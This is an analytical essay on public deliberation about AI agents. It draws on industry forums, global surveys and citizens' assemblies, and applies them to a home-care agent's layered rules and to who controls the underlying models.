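In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants came from nationally representative samples in the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the method. Outside organisations and academics, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy. Participants then met in small groups on an AI-assisted online platform and questioned experts.

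Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred culturally adapted agents to standardised ones. They wanted the agent to ask about their norms rather than guess them from their location or language.

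Neither summary gives before-and-after percentages, so a supplier could learn from them that approval makes people more willing to delegate medical tasks, but not what share of cautious people change their minds. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider range of topics.

The Collective Intelligence Project took part in the forum and also asked more than a thousand people in many countries about agents in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports these early findings:

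- Around eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this made them slower.
- Of those who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error.
- Three quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important.
- Most placed the main responsibility on the companies that build AI, rather than on users or regulators.

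Trust varied by region. About a third of participants in Asia generally trusted AI companies, and they had less confidence in government. Europeans leaned towards public institutions. A supplier that relied on its reputation to reassure clients might therefore do better in some regions than in others. The project's summary does not explain how it selected the participants, so the percentages are only a rough guide to world opinion.

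People probably do want agents to ask for permission, since the same wish appeared in the American survey of what people would delegate. But they may still approve dangerous requests when asked, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment usually did.

### From general opinions to one home

The forums' results become less definite when the home-care organisation tries to use them:

| What people preferred | What it suggests for the home-care agent | What it leaves open |
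|---|---|---|
| Approval before an agent completes a medical task | The client approves each order of medicine. | Whether telling her daughter about a missed pill is a medical task |
| Agents that ask about cultural norms | The agent asks each new client who takes part in decisions about her care. | Whose answer counts if the client and her son disagree |
| Telling the other person when an agent helps with a relationship | The client gets a copy of every message to her daughter. | Whether knowing is enough, or the client must consent |
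| Agents that ask first in high-stakes settings | Clients approve long changes to their visiting times. | How many requests a tired client can consider properly |

Adding participants would not fill the last column, because the missing facts are about particular people. A representative sample also includes few people in any one situation. If 2% of the population received home care, about ten of the 503 participants would, spread across two countries.

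Companies also influence the questions. Meta chooses topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect a whole area of policy rather than a single product, so a proposal to withdraw one product would not qualify. The Industry-Wide Forum asked how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, taking for granted that people will use them. A mandate that is too narrow also limits which questions participants can consider.

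Outside checks can remove slanted answers from the briefing material, but they help less when a question is left off the agenda. Companies need not set the agenda, however. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll the lab held in October 2025 on proposals from a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people. Participants discussed rules that legislators had already written and could still change.

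Meta's account of its process includes no obligation to follow a result or to explain why it rejected one. Amsterdam's executive at least has to weigh its advisory council's advice explicitly. Meta does credit a forum on bullying with a direct role in adding automatic speech detection to its virtual worlds. As further examples of influence, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* mentions notifications about AI activities and a more neutral default experience for agents. A list of the requests Meta refused would be more informative than these examples of requests it granted. Meta has also promised regular updates, and the lab planned calls with participants from every past forum to tell them what happened to their input.

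The organisers have reasonable answers to some of this. They argue that people who must weigh trade-offs give more considered advice than people who react on the spot. CDDRL argues that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. The Collective Intelligence Project points out that companies are deploying agents now. Its *Democracy and AI* warns that without alternatives, "private defaults become global rules".

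This argument is strongest for defaults, because a supplier has to ship the agent with some setting for alerts and cannot consult every client first. An informed public's preference for active choice is a better reason than a developer's guess for leaving the alerts off by default, but it is a poor reason for keeping them off once a client has asked for them.

AI may make it possible to consult more people. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. In a study of 746 people, participants preferred having a representative to giving their input to a single AI model, but most preferred to take part themselves. The representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation.

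Representatives told to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence, so people who know how to instruct an AI could gain an advantage over those who don't. A representative would also struggle with expectations its owner has never put into words, such as the client's objection to a machine phoning her daughter during church.

### One agent with three layers of rules

The supplier can build one home-care agent that takes its rules from three layers, each with different people in charge:

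| Layer | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common floor | Legislators and regulators, with details from a body for the home-care sector | The agent never deceives a client, and she can always find out what it reports about her. |
| Organisation | Clients, care workers and managers, under the mandate | The agent may move a visit by up to 30 minutes without asking. |
| Personal settings | Each person, for their own affairs | The client chooses who hears about her missed pills. |

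The supplier's defaults should apply only where no layer has a rule. The organisation needs a list of these defaults, because otherwise it will not notice which questions the supplier has answered for it.

The layers will sometimes conflict. A simple solution would be to let people add restrictions to a rule from the layer above but never remove any. Suppose another client wants her son told about every missed pill, while her organisation's rule is to wait two days. Under the simple solution the agent would have to refuse, although the delay exists only to protect her privacy. A better rule for conflicts has four parts:

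1. The common floor always applies.
2. Above the floor, people's own settings decide matters that are theirs alone.
3. If a setting would take something away from somebody else, the organisation's rule applies, and the person can ask for an exception.
4. If it is unclear whose matter it is, the agent chooses the action that is easiest to undo and asks a named person to decide.

Here is how this would work in five cases:

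| Conflict | Result |
|---|---|
| The organisation wants to stop giving clients copies of messages about them. | The copies continue, because the floor guarantees that clients can find out. |
| A client wants her son told about every missed pill. | The agent tells him, because the information is hers. |
| A daughter changes her own settings to get every alert about her mother. | The agent ignores the change, because the information isn't the daughter's. |
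| A client wants a setting that stops anyone from moving her breakfast. | The organisation's rule applies, because other clients might have to wait. She can ask for an exception. |
| An update turns on alerts about clients' moods. | The alerts stay off until the clients have decided. |

Parts 2 and 3 of this rule depend on knowing which matters are the client's alone, but almost everything she does affects someone else. If she stops taking her pills, for example, the care worker may have to spend longer with her. The participants should therefore list these matters in advance instead of leaving the agent to work them out.

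A client can also give up a protection because someone pressures her. When she lets her son see more, for example, a facilitator could ask her about it in private, and the setting could expire after three months unless she renews it. These safeguards would not be enough for a few protections, such as the ban on deception, which nobody should be able to waive.

Local rules can also improve the shared ones. If 60 of 200 organisations make the same exception for clients who cannot get to the toilet alone, the sector body should consider adding it to the defaults. It should ask the other 140 first, since some may have found a better solution.

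A community larger than one organisation can also set the middle layer. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations after over 1,000 hours of collective work, or about 25 hours each. Few home-care clients could spare that much time or energy, so a sector body would need shorter meetings or delegates.

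There is more disagreement about who should set the common minimum rules for agents. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn’t in the Room*, objects to a handful of executives and officials making the important decisions about AI without political accountability. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. She is writing about how fast companies develop dangerously powerful AI, but independence would be just as valuable in a body that set minimum rules for agents. Such a body would still need governments, including those that disagreed with it, to enforce the rules.

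### Control of the infrastructure

All three layers assume that the agent can follow the rules people give it. Suppose clients have agreed on a single reminder to take their pills, but the company that trained the underlying model retires that version and the new one keeps urging them. The organisation can change its instructions to the new model, but these may not work, and it cannot retrain the model or bring the old one back.

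Alfrink addresses this kind of dependence in *People's Compute* (2025). He argues that protecting human autonomy requires more than letting people contest individual applications. He proposes that designers shift their attention to the infrastructure that determines which technologies are possible, design for collectives so that people can govern that infrastructure democratically, and start from actual power relations rather than ideals. He wants designers to work inside communities as "accomplices" who help them build the capacity for technological self-determination.

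This argument goes much further than Alfrink's earlier work on contestability. Clients who help write the rules have power over more decisions than a client who can only appeal against a late breakfast, but none of them can decide which models exist, what they cost or when they change. Alfrink explains why a well-run local process can still produce disappointing results, which gives communities a reason to look beyond the process itself.

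It is harder to see how a home-care organisation would act on *People's Compute*, which is a research agenda, and the costs are a serious obstacle. Suresh and colleagues note that only a handful of well-resourced institutions can deploy a foundation model at scale, even when its developers publish it openly. A cooperative of home-care organisations could run a smaller open model on its own computers, and nobody could replace that model without the cooperative's consent. But the cooperative would have to pay for security and repairs, and clients might get a less capable agent.

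Public funding would help with the costs but might not give clients more control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that most existing public computing initiatives mainly serve researchers rather than broader public purposes. Clients would gain no say from a publicly owned data centre that only universities could use. The institute also reports concerns that badly designed programmes could entrench the market concentration they are supposed to reduce.

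Collective control can also work against individuals. If a cooperative's members voted to monitor everyone's pills, the client would need the common floor to protect her from her neighbours as much as she had needed it to protect her from a company.

A more modest remedy is a contract in which the supplier could promise to keep the old version running for six months after an update, while clients and care workers run their tests on the new one. To keep that promise, the supplier would need a similar one from the company that trained the model. An organisation with 200 clients probably couldn't get either promise, but several hundred organisations buying together might.
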